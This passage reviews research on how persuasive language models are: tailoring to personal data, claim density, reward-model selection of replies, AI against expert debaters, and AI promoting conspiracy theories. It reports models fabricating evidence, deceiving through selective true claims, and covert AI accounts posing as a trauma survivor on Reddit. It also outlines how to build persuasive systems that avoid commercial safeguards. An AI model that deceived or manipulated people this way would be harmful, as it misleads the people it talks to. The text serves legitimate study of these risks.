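All of these experiments used written messages that couldn't respond to the reader. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, tested tailoring in live debates and got a much more alarming result. They had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms, each arguing a randomly assigned side against either another person or GPT-4. Half of the opponents received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Each debate lasted ten minutes, and people rated their agreement before and after.

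GPT-4 with personal data about the people it debated raised the odds that they would agree more with their opponent by 81%, compared with a human opponent who had no data. That increase reflects both the data and the switch from a human to GPT-4. Without the data, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22%, which could be chance. Dividing the two odds ratios (1.812 ÷ 1.219 = 1.49) shows that the data itself raised the odds by about 49%. That is a large effect, but each GPT-4 condition had only 150 people, and the difference between them was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). The same data did not detectably help human debaters.

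The debate format may have made personal data unusually valuable. The researchers told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each of the three stages, so it had to pick its arguments carefully. A model with room for twenty arguments has less need to predict which one will work.

It is also unclear what the data changed. In every other condition, people tended to become more convinced of the side they were told to defend, so GPT-4 may have used the data mainly to stop people from persuading themselves. Salvi and colleagues found almost no difference in style between GPT-4's tailored and untailored arguments, so if tailoring worked, it must have worked through the choice of arguments rather than features such as emotional tone or reading difficulty.

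### Three ways to use a profile

The Levers study gives a much more precise estimate because Hackenburg and colleagues randomized access to personal data across tens of thousands of conversations. They tried three methods.

The simplest method was to put the person's initial rating and written explanation in the prompt. For a model arguing for a carbon tax, the prompt might include a support rating of 30 out of 100 and an explanation that the person was worried about heating bills.

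The second method was fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on chosen examples. The researchers selected about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment and trained models to imitate them. About half of these conversations came with the person's details, so a model could in principle learn which approaches had worked on which people.

The third method used the reward model, a second model that chose among the persuader's candidate replies. The researchers trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. In a random half of cases, they also gave it the person's details, so it could choose the best reply for that person rather than for anyone who had said the same things.

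Across all three methods, personal data added 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method added more than 1 point in any of the experiments. The average persuasive conversation moved people by 9.4 points, so tailoring accounted for about a twentieth of the effect. The benefit is almost certainly real but small for the kinds of data and models in the study.

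This conclusion may not extend to every possible method, because personal data could hardly have produced a large gain through tools that achieved so little themselves. Fine-tuning barely improved persuasion with or without personal data (by 0.26pp, which could be chance). The reward model added 2.32pp for open models but only about 0.63pp for commercial ones, perhaps because the commercial models' candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much. A reward model could have a larger effect if the persuader wrote 20 radically different replies.

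This objection doesn't apply to the first method, which gave the data directly to the persuading model. It also can't explain why the prompt that told models to appeal to the person's moral values did worse than the one that simply told them to be as persuasive as possible. Fitting an argument to someone's values is close to what advocates of psychological tailoring recommend.

### What a conversation already reveals

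The models without personal data could still adapt to whatever people told them, so the 0.43pp difference doesn't show that adapting to people is useless. Someone who opposes a carbon tax because of heating bills will probably mention them in their first or second message, so a model with the person's profile knows about the concern only one turn earlier. Knowing it one turn earlier could add very little persuasion, even if responding to the concern is crucial.

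Comparing a conversation with a fixed text is one way to look for the value of adaptation. Some participants in the Levers study read a 200-word persuasive message from the same model instead of talking to it. Conversation was more persuasive than the message by 2.94 percentage points (41% in relative terms) with GPT-4o and by 3.60 points (52%) with GPT-4.5. Both differences are several times larger than the gain from personal data.

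We can't attribute all of that advantage to adaptation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, far longer than it takes to read 200 words, so the model could make many more factual claims. Having to write replies may also have made people think harder about the issue. To isolate adaptation, researchers could show people a text as long and as full of facts as a typical conversation, or a transcript of the model's conversation with somebody else. The comparison with 200-word messages doesn't isolate it, so adaptation might account for most of the 3 or so points or for very little.

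In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) compared a generic message with customized and interactive ones on controversial US issues, and found neither kind clearly more persuasive than the generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their much larger study contradicts the finding on conversation, and its size makes it the better guide to whether conversation persuades better than a short text. Still, the conflict suggests that interaction doesn't always make a message more persuasive.

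Deep canvassing, the Levers strategy of listening at length before arguing, did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive. It should have worked well if knowing more about someone were the key to persuading them. But conversations had at most ten turns, so each turn the model spent listening left fewer for arguing. The result shows that listening wasn't worth the lost turns in a short chat, though it might be in a longer one.

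### Ratings, opinions and money

Some of the disagreement about tailoring comes from differences in what researchers measured. Simchon's and Matz's teams mostly asked people how persuasive a message was, whereas Hackenburg's and Salvi's teams asked people about the issue itself. Someone can call an ad persuasive because they already agreed with it. Simchon and colleagues calculated that better matching would persuade an extra 2,490 people in every 100,000, but they counted anyone who rated an ad above the middle of the scale as persuaded. That number can't be read as votes, although the researchers compare it with election margins.

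They defend their measure by citing a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between self-reported persuasion and attitudes or intentions. That correlation explains only about 17% of the variation (0.41² = 0.17). Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, warn that ratings of a message's effectiveness may overestimate its real effect. Their own meta-analysis can't settle whether tailoring makes messages more persuasive, since only one of its 12 estimates involved personal data.

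In one study by Matz and colleagues, the effect of matching a message to its audience depended on how it was measured. Each of 320 people saw one of two iPhone ads and one of two climate speeches. They rated the messages that matched them as more effective, but matching didn't significantly increase how much they were willing to pay for the phone or donate to the politician.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments, with 658 and 642 Americans. Each participant read six short posts from cancer charities and could divide a real ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the other half. Some posts were generic, some addressed the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and some addressed the opposite sort of person, so an older, religious, right-wing man might read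 an appeal aimed at young, secular, left-wing women.

In the first experiment, tailored posts raised no more money than generic ones. In the second, they received 13.7% of the bonus on average, against 11.1% for generic posts, a gain of about a quarter of a cent per post. Better tailoring by GPT-4.5 can't explain the change, because the researchers reused its posts from the first experiment, but they did recruit new human writers, who wrote for people like themselves. Because all six charities competed for the same ten cents, the result shows that tailored posts can win a larger share of a fixed sum, not that they make people more generous.

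In the second experiment, readers rated GPT-4.5's tailored and generic posts as about equally persuasive (4.93 and 4.94 out of 7), even though the tailored posts raised more money overall. Ratings can therefore understate an effect on behaviour as well as overstate it, so a study that measures only ratings or only behaviour is weak evidence about the other.

Evidence from commercial ads adds little to the case for tailoring. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) tested one-line ads that GPT-3.5 wrote for an imaginary phone. People high in openness rated the ad written for them 4.14 out of 5 on average, against 3.71 from other people. But both groups saw the same ad, and open people may simply like new phones more. People high in neuroticism did not rate the ad written for them higher than other people did, and if anything they were less inclined to buy.

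In a second study, 800 people chose between human-made ads and untailored AI-made ads that used general techniques such as expert endorsement. They preferred the AI-made ads 59.1% to 40.9%. This shows that a model can beat human advertisers without knowing anything about the customer, though the study had no tailored ads for comparison.

### Richer profiles

The profiles may have been too thin. A model given only someone's age and party has much less information than a company with years of that person's messages, or a headset that can measure their pulse. The Levers profiles were richer than that, because they included people's own reasons for their views on the exact issue under discussion. It is hard to think of more relevant data for a single political argument, but the profiles contained nothing about personality or mood.

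*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that adapted to people's physiological responses. Twenty-four participants wore a virtual reality headset and talked with a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot that argued against their opinions. In some conversations, the chatbot secretly received data on their heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer their state and adjust its tone. Participants rated it 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale in those conversations. Over the whole experiment, including conversations after the researchers had revealed the sensing, participants' opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position when it had the data.

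That shift is equivalent to almost 10 points on a 0 to 100 scale, about the same as the effect of an entire conversation in the Levers study. The estimate is extremely rough because the study had only 24 people, and the 95% interval runs from 1 to 18 points. The study also can't show whether the signals mattered, because the chatbot always received them together with the instructions to adapt. With both, it asked fewer questions and made more direct statements, and this more assertive style might have been persuasive regardless of the person's heart rate. A fairer test would give the chatbot the same instructions but someone else's heart rate.

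A benchmark with simulated people appears to give stronger evidence that rich profiles help. *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) had ten leading models debate simulated opponents with detailed personalities. Giving the models the full profile raised their persuasion scores by 18.24% on average. But the opponents were language models instructed to act out those same profiles, and another language model did the scoring. A profile determines a simulated person's behaviour far more completely than the information in any database determines a real person's. The study also compared simulated opponents with real ones, but only in 50 conversations with five people, and the persuasion scores correlated at a moderate 0.45.

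Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly deployed AI accounts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and mark the replies that change their minds. Some replies were tailored to profiles that a model had inferred from people's past posts. The researchers' draft reported success rates of 18% for tailored replies and 17% for generic ones. They had not asked the forum's members for consent, and some of the accounts posed as, for example, a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. After a public outcry, they decided not to publish. The invented identities may have made the replies more persuasive, and people who post on the forum are already open to changing their minds. The small gap between tailored and generic replies fits the Levers result, but the study is too flawed to confirm it.

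### Cheap tailoring and wrong profiles

Even a small gain can be worth having if it costs little. Suppose a campaign holds a million conversations, each with the average Levers effect of 9.4pp. If tailoring adds 0.43pp to each, that is equivalent to holding about 46,000 more conversations (0.43 ÷ 9.4 = 4.6%). A campaign that already has data on its audience only has to paste it into each prompt, for a fraction of a cent. Most of this gain is also attributable to AI, because no earlier campaign could have written a million individual arguments.

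But the calculation depends on the profiles being right. In the first experiment by Caffier and colleagues, readers rated GPT-4.5's correctly tailored posts no higher than its generic ones, and rated its wrongly tailored posts clearly lower, by about a third of a standard deviation. On those ratings, a charity with any wrong profiles would do better to send everyone the generic post. Wrong profiles didn't clearly lower the ratings of human writers' posts, possibly because GPT-4.5 followed the profiles more closely, so its posts suited readers less when the profiles were wrong. In the second experiment, posts tailored to wrong profiles raised about as much money as generic posts, so a charity that cared only about donations would have risked little by tailoring.

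These wrong profiles were also less accurate than most real ones, because they reversed nearly every characteristic. A commercial database is more likely to have someone's age and gender right but their religion wrong. A model may also detect and drop a wrong assumption during a conversation, which it can't do in a written appeal.

An attacker who already has decent data therefore has good reason to use it. In the example, an attacker who would have to buy or steal the data breaks even if it costs 4.6% as much as getting people to talk to the chatbot. If it costs more than that, the attacker would do better to spend the money on extra conversations.

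## Why do conversations full of factual claims persuade, and must the claims be true?

In the Levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues compared a basic prompt, which told the model only to be as persuasive as it could, with an information prompt, which told it to argue with facts and evidence. Conversations moved people by 8.34 percentage points on average with the basic prompt and by 10.60 points with the information prompt, which is 27% more. This increase of about 2.3 points is more than five times the 0.43-point increase from giving a model personal data.

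The results for the other prompts suggest why. The table compares each prompt with the basic one in the third experiment, which used the most advanced models.

| Prompt | Claims per conversation | Persuasion compared with basic prompt (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and evidence | 21.8 | +2.8 |
| Mix of all strategies | 12.4 | +1.9 |
| Debate | 12.8 | +1.2 |
| Basic prompt | 4.3 | 0 |
| Storytelling | 6.9 | −0.8 |
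| What other people think | 12.0 | −0.9 |
| Moral values | 2.1 | −1.8 |
| Deep canvassing | 2.4 | −3.5 |

The prompt that produced the most claims was the most persuasive, and the two that produced the fewest were the least persuasive. Across all the experiments, each additional claim was associated with an extra 0.30 points of persuasion. The researchers calculated this from the average for each prompt. Comparing individual conversations could mislead, because an interested participant who asks a lot of questions will draw more claims out of a model and may also be easier to persuade. Comparing prompts avoids this problem because the researchers assigned them at random.

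The prompt about what other people think is an exception to the pattern, because it produced nearly three times as many claims as the basic prompt but persuaded slightly less. A claim that 62% of British adults support a policy, for example, is easy to check but gives people little reason to support it. The kind of claim probably matters as well as the number of claims.

Each additional claim also seems to add less persuasion. In the larger set of GPT-4o conversations in the first experiment, the information prompt produced 6.4 more claims than the basic prompt and 2.65 more points of persuasion, or 0.41 points per claim. In the third experiment, it produced 17.5 more claims but only 2.8 more points, or 0.16 points per claim. The experiments used different models, so the comparison isn't clean, but it's a reason not to predict the effect of a conversation with very many claims by multiplying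 their number by 0.30.

Hackenburg and colleagues also predicted how many claims each combination of model, training method, prompt and personal data in the study would produce. These predictions could explain less than half of the variation in persuasiveness across all models (44%), but 75% across models that companies had trained themselves, such as GPT-4.5.

The software that counted claims might have favoured a certain style of writing, so the researchers also checked participants' own ratings of how much they had learned. Across prompts, these ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with persuasion, compared with 0.77 for the claim counts. But the ratings have a weakness too, because someone who has just changed their mind may conclude that they must have learned something.

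### Training a model to choose persuasive replies

Persuasion post-training can make a model more persuasive without changing its prompt. The most successful method in the Levers study used a reward model to choose among the persuading model's candidate replies. The researchers cut earlier conversations off at every turn and trained a version of GPT-4o to predict from each fragment how persuasive the whole conversation would be. It also learned to predict the person's next message, whether they would give the latest message a thumbs-up, and how they would rate the conversation. These extra tasks made it less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the data.

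The persuading model itself stayed the same. It benefited as a mediocre speechwriter would from an editor who had seen thousands of audiences react.

The method helped weak models most. It raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model small enough to run on a good laptop, from about 6 points to about 9. That made the model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of the far larger GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial models.

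This is plausible, but the small model relied on a reward model to choose its replies, and that reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service. An attacker who wanted to avoid OpenAI would need to train an open model to choose replies, and the study didn't test how well that works. The attacker would also need tens of thousands of conversations with opinions measured before and after, which are expensive to collect. AISI's policy is not to share such transcripts, partly because other people could use them to train persuasive models.

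Information density explains little of the reward model's success. Across the two open models in that experiment, the reward model raised persuasion by 2.32 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, those claims would account for about 0.35 points, or 15% of the gain. The rest must have come from something else, such as better claims, clearer explanations or better timing. A threat model that treated persuasion post-training only as a way to add facts would therefore miss most of its effect.

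The reward model may also have more potential than these results suggest. It could select only among replies that followed the same prompt, so it could not switch from stories to statistics when a conversation called for it. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that a version able to switch strategies would do better.

### Bigger models

The Levers study suggests that a model's size adds less to its persuasiveness than its training does, and less than people who worry about persuasive AI often assume. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for a model's initial training was associated with 1.59 points more persuasion (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). The increase was 1.83 points among open models to which the researchers had given identical further training. Among models that companies had trained in their own ways, it was 0.32 points, with an interval too wide to tell whether size mattered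 (−1.18 to 1.85). Companies don't publish the size of these models, so the researchers relied on outside estimates.

Two versions of GPT-4o illustrate how much training can matter. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although they were thought to be the same size. The study estimates that using a hundred times as much computing power would produce a smaller gain, of 3.19 points. The newer version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were probably much larger.

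With prompts other than the information prompt, the newer version of GPT-4o averaged 9.4 claims per conversation, compared with 2.9 for the older version. The researchers couldn't see what OpenAI had changed, so they can't tell whether OpenAI meant to make the model more persuasive. Either way, a routine update can make a model considerably more persuasive without making it bigger.

### AI against expert humans

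AI has an advantage over people because it can pack more information into a conversation. People can't type hundreds of well-informed words in a second. Some of the Levers researchers and their colleagues tested whether this advantage was enough to beat experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on political opinions and a fourth in which AI also raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers did.

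In the opinion experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy stances, then chatted by text with a person or an AI without being told which. The median conversation had six turns and lasted 14 minutes. The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, used the information prompt that had done best in the Levers study. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

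The human persuaders ranged from random members of the public to champion debaters. The "tournament winners" were roughly the best tenth of 1,154 people in a four-round persuasion contest. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten stances, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

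| Persuaders | Number | Effect on opinions (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's average effect in the first two experiments was 13.9 points. The most persuasive person, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, although the statistical method pulls individual estimates towards the group average. AI also led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points.

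Laypeople are often a more relevant baseline than champion debaters for estimating uplift. A propagandist who needs 100,000 conversations can't hire champions for 100,000 hours and would probably have to employ ordinary people. AI moved opinions almost three times as far per conversation as random laypeople did. However, the experiment probably understates what a human operation could achieve. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-generated text out of the human conversations, but real propagandists can paste in prepared answers. The persuaders were also strangers to their audience, and a friend or trusted doctor might do better.

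Coaching helped the debaters only a little. They spent eight hours with a tool that let them talk to the AI and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved someone, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more claims, but their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. (The table makes the improvement in AI's lead look even smaller because its last row compares the debaters with AI in the same experiment, while the other rows use AI's average across all three. Measured against AI in the same experiment, AI's lead fell from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 afterwards.)

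### The throughput test

In the second experiment, the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages for some participants. The debaters had averaged 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds to write each one, whereas the AI had averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. The slowed AI waited about 92 seconds before each reply and wrote about 55 words. Models are bad at writing to an exact length, so the researchers adjusted the requested length every day to bring the average close to the debaters'.

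Slowing the AI removed its entire advantage over the coached debaters. The slowed AI made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and its effect fell by 4.2 points, leaving a difference of 0.0 points between it and the debaters (95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6). Its conversations had just as many turns as the full-speed AI's, so the number of turns doesn't explain the full-speed AI's advantage.

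The test is good evidence that AI's advantage over experts comes from throughput. If AI had won by understanding people better or choosing its words more skillfully, it should have kept some of its lead when it wrote short messages slowly. (Brevity might also have prevented it from using those skills, but the debaters had the same handicap.)

### Does the number of claims do the persuading?

The throughput test provides weaker evidence about claims because the researchers randomly assigned people to a fast or slow AI but did not randomly assign the number of claims. The limits also cut the text from roughly 1,900 words per conversation to 350 and made people wait for every reply. Any of these changes could have reduced persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may give people less chance to think of objections. People may also have lost interest while waiting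 a minute and a half for two or three sentences.

When the researchers slowed the AI, participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by only 6 or 7 points, and participants thought the AI seemed more human. This fits the theory that slowing the AI mainly reduced the information it gave, though participants clearly liked the conversations less too.

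The researchers also compared 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. The average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, explained 89% of the variation in the groups' persuasiveness. When a statistical model included both the number of claims and the number of words, persuasion was more closely related to claims. But longer messages usually contain more claims, so the model can't separate the two as reliably as an experiment could.

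The coached debaters are a problem for the claims theory. Their claims rose by 54%, or about 1.6 per conversation, which implies an increase from roughly three to between four and five. The slowed AI made about 12 but was no more persuasive. If only the number of claims mattered, it should have been much more persuasive. Over the whole sample, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI after adjusting for the number of claims (95% interval −0.1 to 3.0). This difference could be chance, or each claim may be more persuasive when a good debater makes it.

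A cleaner experiment would keep the length and speed of replies the same and randomly vary how many claims they contain. For example, one AI might use 300 words to make and explain three claims, while another might use 300 words to make ten claims without explaining any. Neither study by Hackenburg's teams did this. They do show that asking a model for facts makes it more persuasive, and that forcing it to write briefly and slowly makes it less persuasive. The number of claims is the best available explanation for both results, but this is still an inference.

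### Why more claims might work better

Hackenburg and colleagues say they can't tell from their data how claims persuade people, if they do. They offer three possibilities: the effects of individual claims may add up, a longer list may be more likely to include a claim that convinces a particular person, or people may take a large number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

One theory is that claims simply add up, with each one moving a person a little further. The diminishing returns in the Levers study count against the simplest version, in which every claim has the same effect. But returns would also diminish if the model used its strongest claims first or if people stopped paying attention.

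The idea that a single claim convinces each person predicts diminishing returns without extra assumptions. Suppose each claim has a 10% chance of being the one that convinces someone. The chance that at least one of n claims succeeds is then 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or 72% for 12 claims and 98% for 37. Tripling the number of claims would therefore increase persuasion by a little over a third. In the throughput test, the full-speed AI made three times as many claims as the slowed AI and was about 40% more persuasive. The 10% is invented, so the match only illustrates that the theory could produce effects of the right size.

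This theory would also help explain why personal data added so little to the long Levers conversations but seemed to help GPT-4 in short debates, where it had room for only a few arguments.

If people treat quantity as a sign of strength, the content of the claims matters much less. Someone who sees fifteen statistics may decide the case is solid without weighing any of them, and false statistics would work as well as true ones. The prompt about what other people think performed poorly despite producing 12 claims per conversation, which is evidence against the theory that quantity alone persuades.

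If claims persuade by adding up, or because one of them convinces the person, an attacker needs a supply of relevant arguments, which is easier to find for some causes than for others. If quantity alone is enough, the attacker can promote any cause. Researchers could test whether quantity is enough by mixing weak or irrelevant claims into a conversation. They could also use the thumbs-up ratings that participants in the Levers study could give to individual messages. If one argument usually persuades people on its own, their opinions should depend more on whether any message won them over than on how many claims they saw.

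### Accuracy falls as density rises

Most of what the models told people in the Levers study was true. Another AI model with web access rated 81% of their claims as more accurate than inaccurate, and its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. But the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate.

With the information prompt, the share of claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, from 82% to 72% for GPT-4.5, and from 73% to 45% for Grok-3. The reward model reduced the accuracy of open models by about 2 points. OpenAI's own retraining of GPT-4o made it much more persuasive but reduced its accuracy by 12.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also selected the combinations of model, prompt and training that they expected to be most persuasive. Conversations using these combinations moved people by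 15.9 points and contained 22.5 claims on average, of which 30% were inaccurate.

These figures are consistent with the models persuading people by lying, but also with falsehood being only a by-product of making more claims per conversation. Without the information prompt, GPT-4o's March 2025 version made about 9 claims per conversation, roughly 2 of them inaccurate. With the prompt, it made about 28, roughly 11 of them inaccurate. Nearly half of the 18 or so additional claims were inaccurate.

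A likely reason is that a model uses the facts it recalls most reliably first. If it has to produce three times as many, it turns to obscure ones that it recalls poorly, or makes some up. The extra claims make the conversation more persuasive, but they are also more often false. Persuasion and inaccuracy would rise together even if the false claims convinced nobody, because the number of true claims also more than doubled.

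Several results support this explanation. Training models to imitate persuasive conversations made them 4.9 points more accurate without making them less persuasive. With the information prompt, Grok-3 and GPT-4.5 each made about 16 accurate claims per conversation. Grok-3 made three times as many inaccurate claims as GPT-4.5 but persuaded people less (11.8 points versus 15.5). Across the conditions in that experiment, each additional accurate claim was associated with 0.31 points more persuasion, and each additional inaccurate claim with almost none. These comparisons involve different models or training methods, so accuracy isn't the only thing that changed.

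The researchers also tested lying by telling Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model, to use fabricated information. This made it 0.73 points less persuasive than the ordinary information prompt did. The difference could be due to chance, but the 95% interval rules out a gain of more than about 0.3 points. However, the model's share of accurate claims fell by only 2.5 points, to 73%, so the test shows very little about how persuasive heavier fabrication could be.

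### People can't tell which claims are false

Inaccurate claims can do harm even as a by-product, particularly if nobody notices them. In the expert study, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their conversation partner had lied or made things up. Their answers were almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims, with a correlation of 0.05. People who heard inaccurate claims were as likely to feel they had learned a lot as people who heard accurate ones.

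In this study, accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with persuasion. That seems to conflict with the Levers result, in which inaccurate claims added almost nothing. Neither study randomly varied accuracy, so the models that made more false claims may have differed in other ways. The expert study's result is more plausible, because it's hard to see how people could ignore false claims they can't recognize. But neither result suggests that a false claim persuades better than a true one.

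An attacker arguing about a policy doesn't need true claims to persuade people, but using only true ones wouldn't be much of a limitation, because there are usually plenty of accurate facts on both sides of a dispute over carbon taxes or housing. Ignoring accuracy saves the attacker the effort of checking and allows more claims, yet an honest campaign with the same model could be nearly as persuasive.

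### Promoting conspiracy theories

When the conclusion itself is false, there may not be enough true facts to support it. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the idea that the government controls people's behavior with aircraft trails. To take part, they had to rate their belief in it between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. An AI then argued for or against the theory, and the participants rated their belief again. A fact-checking model classified 91% of the theories as false.

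The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with nearly all safeguards removed. Arguing for a theory raised belief in it by 13.6 points, and arguing against one lowered belief by 12.1. The second experiment used the ordinary version of GPT-4o, whose safeguards made almost no difference. The model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations and raised belief by 11.9 points.

On average, the models could mislead people about as well as they could correct them. But large shifts were more common with corrections in the first experiment, where 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it.

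In the third experiment, the researchers added an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. In conversations that promoted a theory, the share of clearly false claims fell from 23% to 6%, and the rise in belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. Arguments against the theories remained about as effective. The size of the drop is uncertain because the researchers didn't randomly assign people between the second and third experiments, and participants in the third were on average 11 years younger. But a difference between the samples would probably also have changed the effect of arguments against the theories.

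Part of the drop occurred because the model did not try to promote the theory in about 15% of conversations. It often ended up arguing against the theory as it went through the accurate facts, and belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points. Costello and colleagues attribute the overall drop largely to these conversations, but their figures imply that belief rose by about 7.8 points in the other 85%, well below the original 11.9. So weaker arguments account for a little over half of the drop, and the model's failure to follow its instructions accounts for the rest.

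This complicates the idea that falsehood is only a by-product. Conversations contained about 12 substantive claims with or without the accuracy instruction, so the model became less persuasive without making many fewer claims. That count includes arguments both for and against the theories, though, so the number of claims in favour may have fallen. The simplest explanation is that falsehood helps when true supporting facts are scarce. A model can make many true claims in favour of a carbon tax, but it will soon run out of true claims that support the idea that the Moon landing was faked.

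A model limited to true claims can still mislead. It can stress suspicious details, leave out the innocent explanation and let the reader draw the wrong conclusion, which psychologists call paltering. Even in the most accurate quarter of conversations with the ordinary GPT-4o, belief in the conspiracy theory rose by 11.5 points. An accuracy instruction also works only if the person writing the model's instructions wants accuracy, and an attacker with an open model can leave it out.

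The fourth experiment explicitly allowed four newer models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, and 41% of its supporting claims were false. Grok 4 raised belief by 20.9 points with 82% of its supporting claims false, and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1 points with 89% false. The most persuasive of the three therefore had the smallest share of false claims. This ranking proves little because it covers only three models, which followed their instructions at different rates, but it doesn't support the idea that more lying means more persuasion. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions and lowered belief by 14.0 points.

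This experiment also measured whether people would share the ideas. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory and said how likely they would be to share it. After arguments against the theory, the share of people willing to publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. After arguments in favour, it rose by only 8 or 9 points with Claude and Grok, which could be chance, and did not clearly change with Gemini. Many people seem to come to believe a conspiracy theory more without wanting to say so in public, so an attacker may not be able to count on converts to recruit others.

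Corrections worked well too. After the first AI had argued in favour, another AI rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment this lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving people less convinced than when they started. But the researchers delivered the correction immediately, to everyone, and with a full transcript of what the first AI had said. Someone who meets a dishonest chatbot outside an experiment is unlikely to get any of that.

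## Does hearing a claim repeatedly change what people believe?

The chatbots in the Levers study made many different claims, whereas advertisers and propagandists have more often repeated a few. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that repetition makes a statement seem truer, but there is much less evidence that it changes what people think of a policy or how they vote.

### The illusory truth effect

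In *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) gave people 60 plausible but obscure statements and asked how sure they were that each one was true or false. One true statement was that lithium is the lightest metal, and one false statement was that the capybara is the largest marsupial (it is a rodent). People gave ratings in three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements appeared in every session and others in only one. People became more confident that the repeated statements were true, whether or not they were, while ratings of the others did not change.

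Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment today, people first read a list of statements and rate each one on something other than its truth, such as how interesting it is. Minutes or weeks later, they rate the truth of a longer list that mixes the old statements with new ones. Different people get different statements in the first list, so the old ones are no more plausible than the new ones on average. The effect is the difference between the truth ratings of the old and new statements.

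The usual explanation is that people understand a statement more easily the second time and take that ease as a sign of truth. This is often a sensible shortcut, but it misleads people when the ease comes only from repetition. The explanation is supported by the finding that statements in an easy-to-read font also seem truer, even without repetition. It is also supported by experiments in which the effect reversed after people were taught to associate ease with falsehood. In a newer theory, repetition strengthens the links in memory between the things a statement mentions, which would also make the statement easier to process.

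In 2010 Dechêne and colleagues pooled 51 studies and found that people rated repeated statements 0.53 standard deviations truer than new ones. The effect was 0.39 when comparing ratings of the same statement before and after repetition. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. They found signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished, and estimated an effect of 0.37 after correcting for this.

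If answers on a 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, an effect of 0.37 standard deviations is about 9 points. That is as much as an average Levers conversation achieved in nine minutes, but the comparison overstates the effect of repetition. Experimenters often average each person's ratings over many statements, which narrows the spread of answers and makes the effect look larger in standard deviations. They also choose statements that people know little about and care little about. For news headlines, which are closer to what a propagandist would spread, Ye and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.17 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.34.

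The effect also depends on how people first read a statement. It averaged 0.47 when they read passively. When they had to judge the statement's truth straight away, it averaged only 0.10, which could be due to chance. Someone scrolling through a social media feed is probably closer to the passive reader.

### Knowledge and plausibility

Repeating a false statement, such as "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth", can make it seem truer even to people who know that the Pacific is larger. Researchers used to assume that repetition worked only on people who didn't know the answer. In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) checked what participants knew after the experiment and found that it had also worked on those who did. Their statistical model suggested that people sometimes judge a statement by how easy it is to process, without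 consulting their memory. Repetition had not erased the participants' knowledge, since they could still give the right answer when asked.

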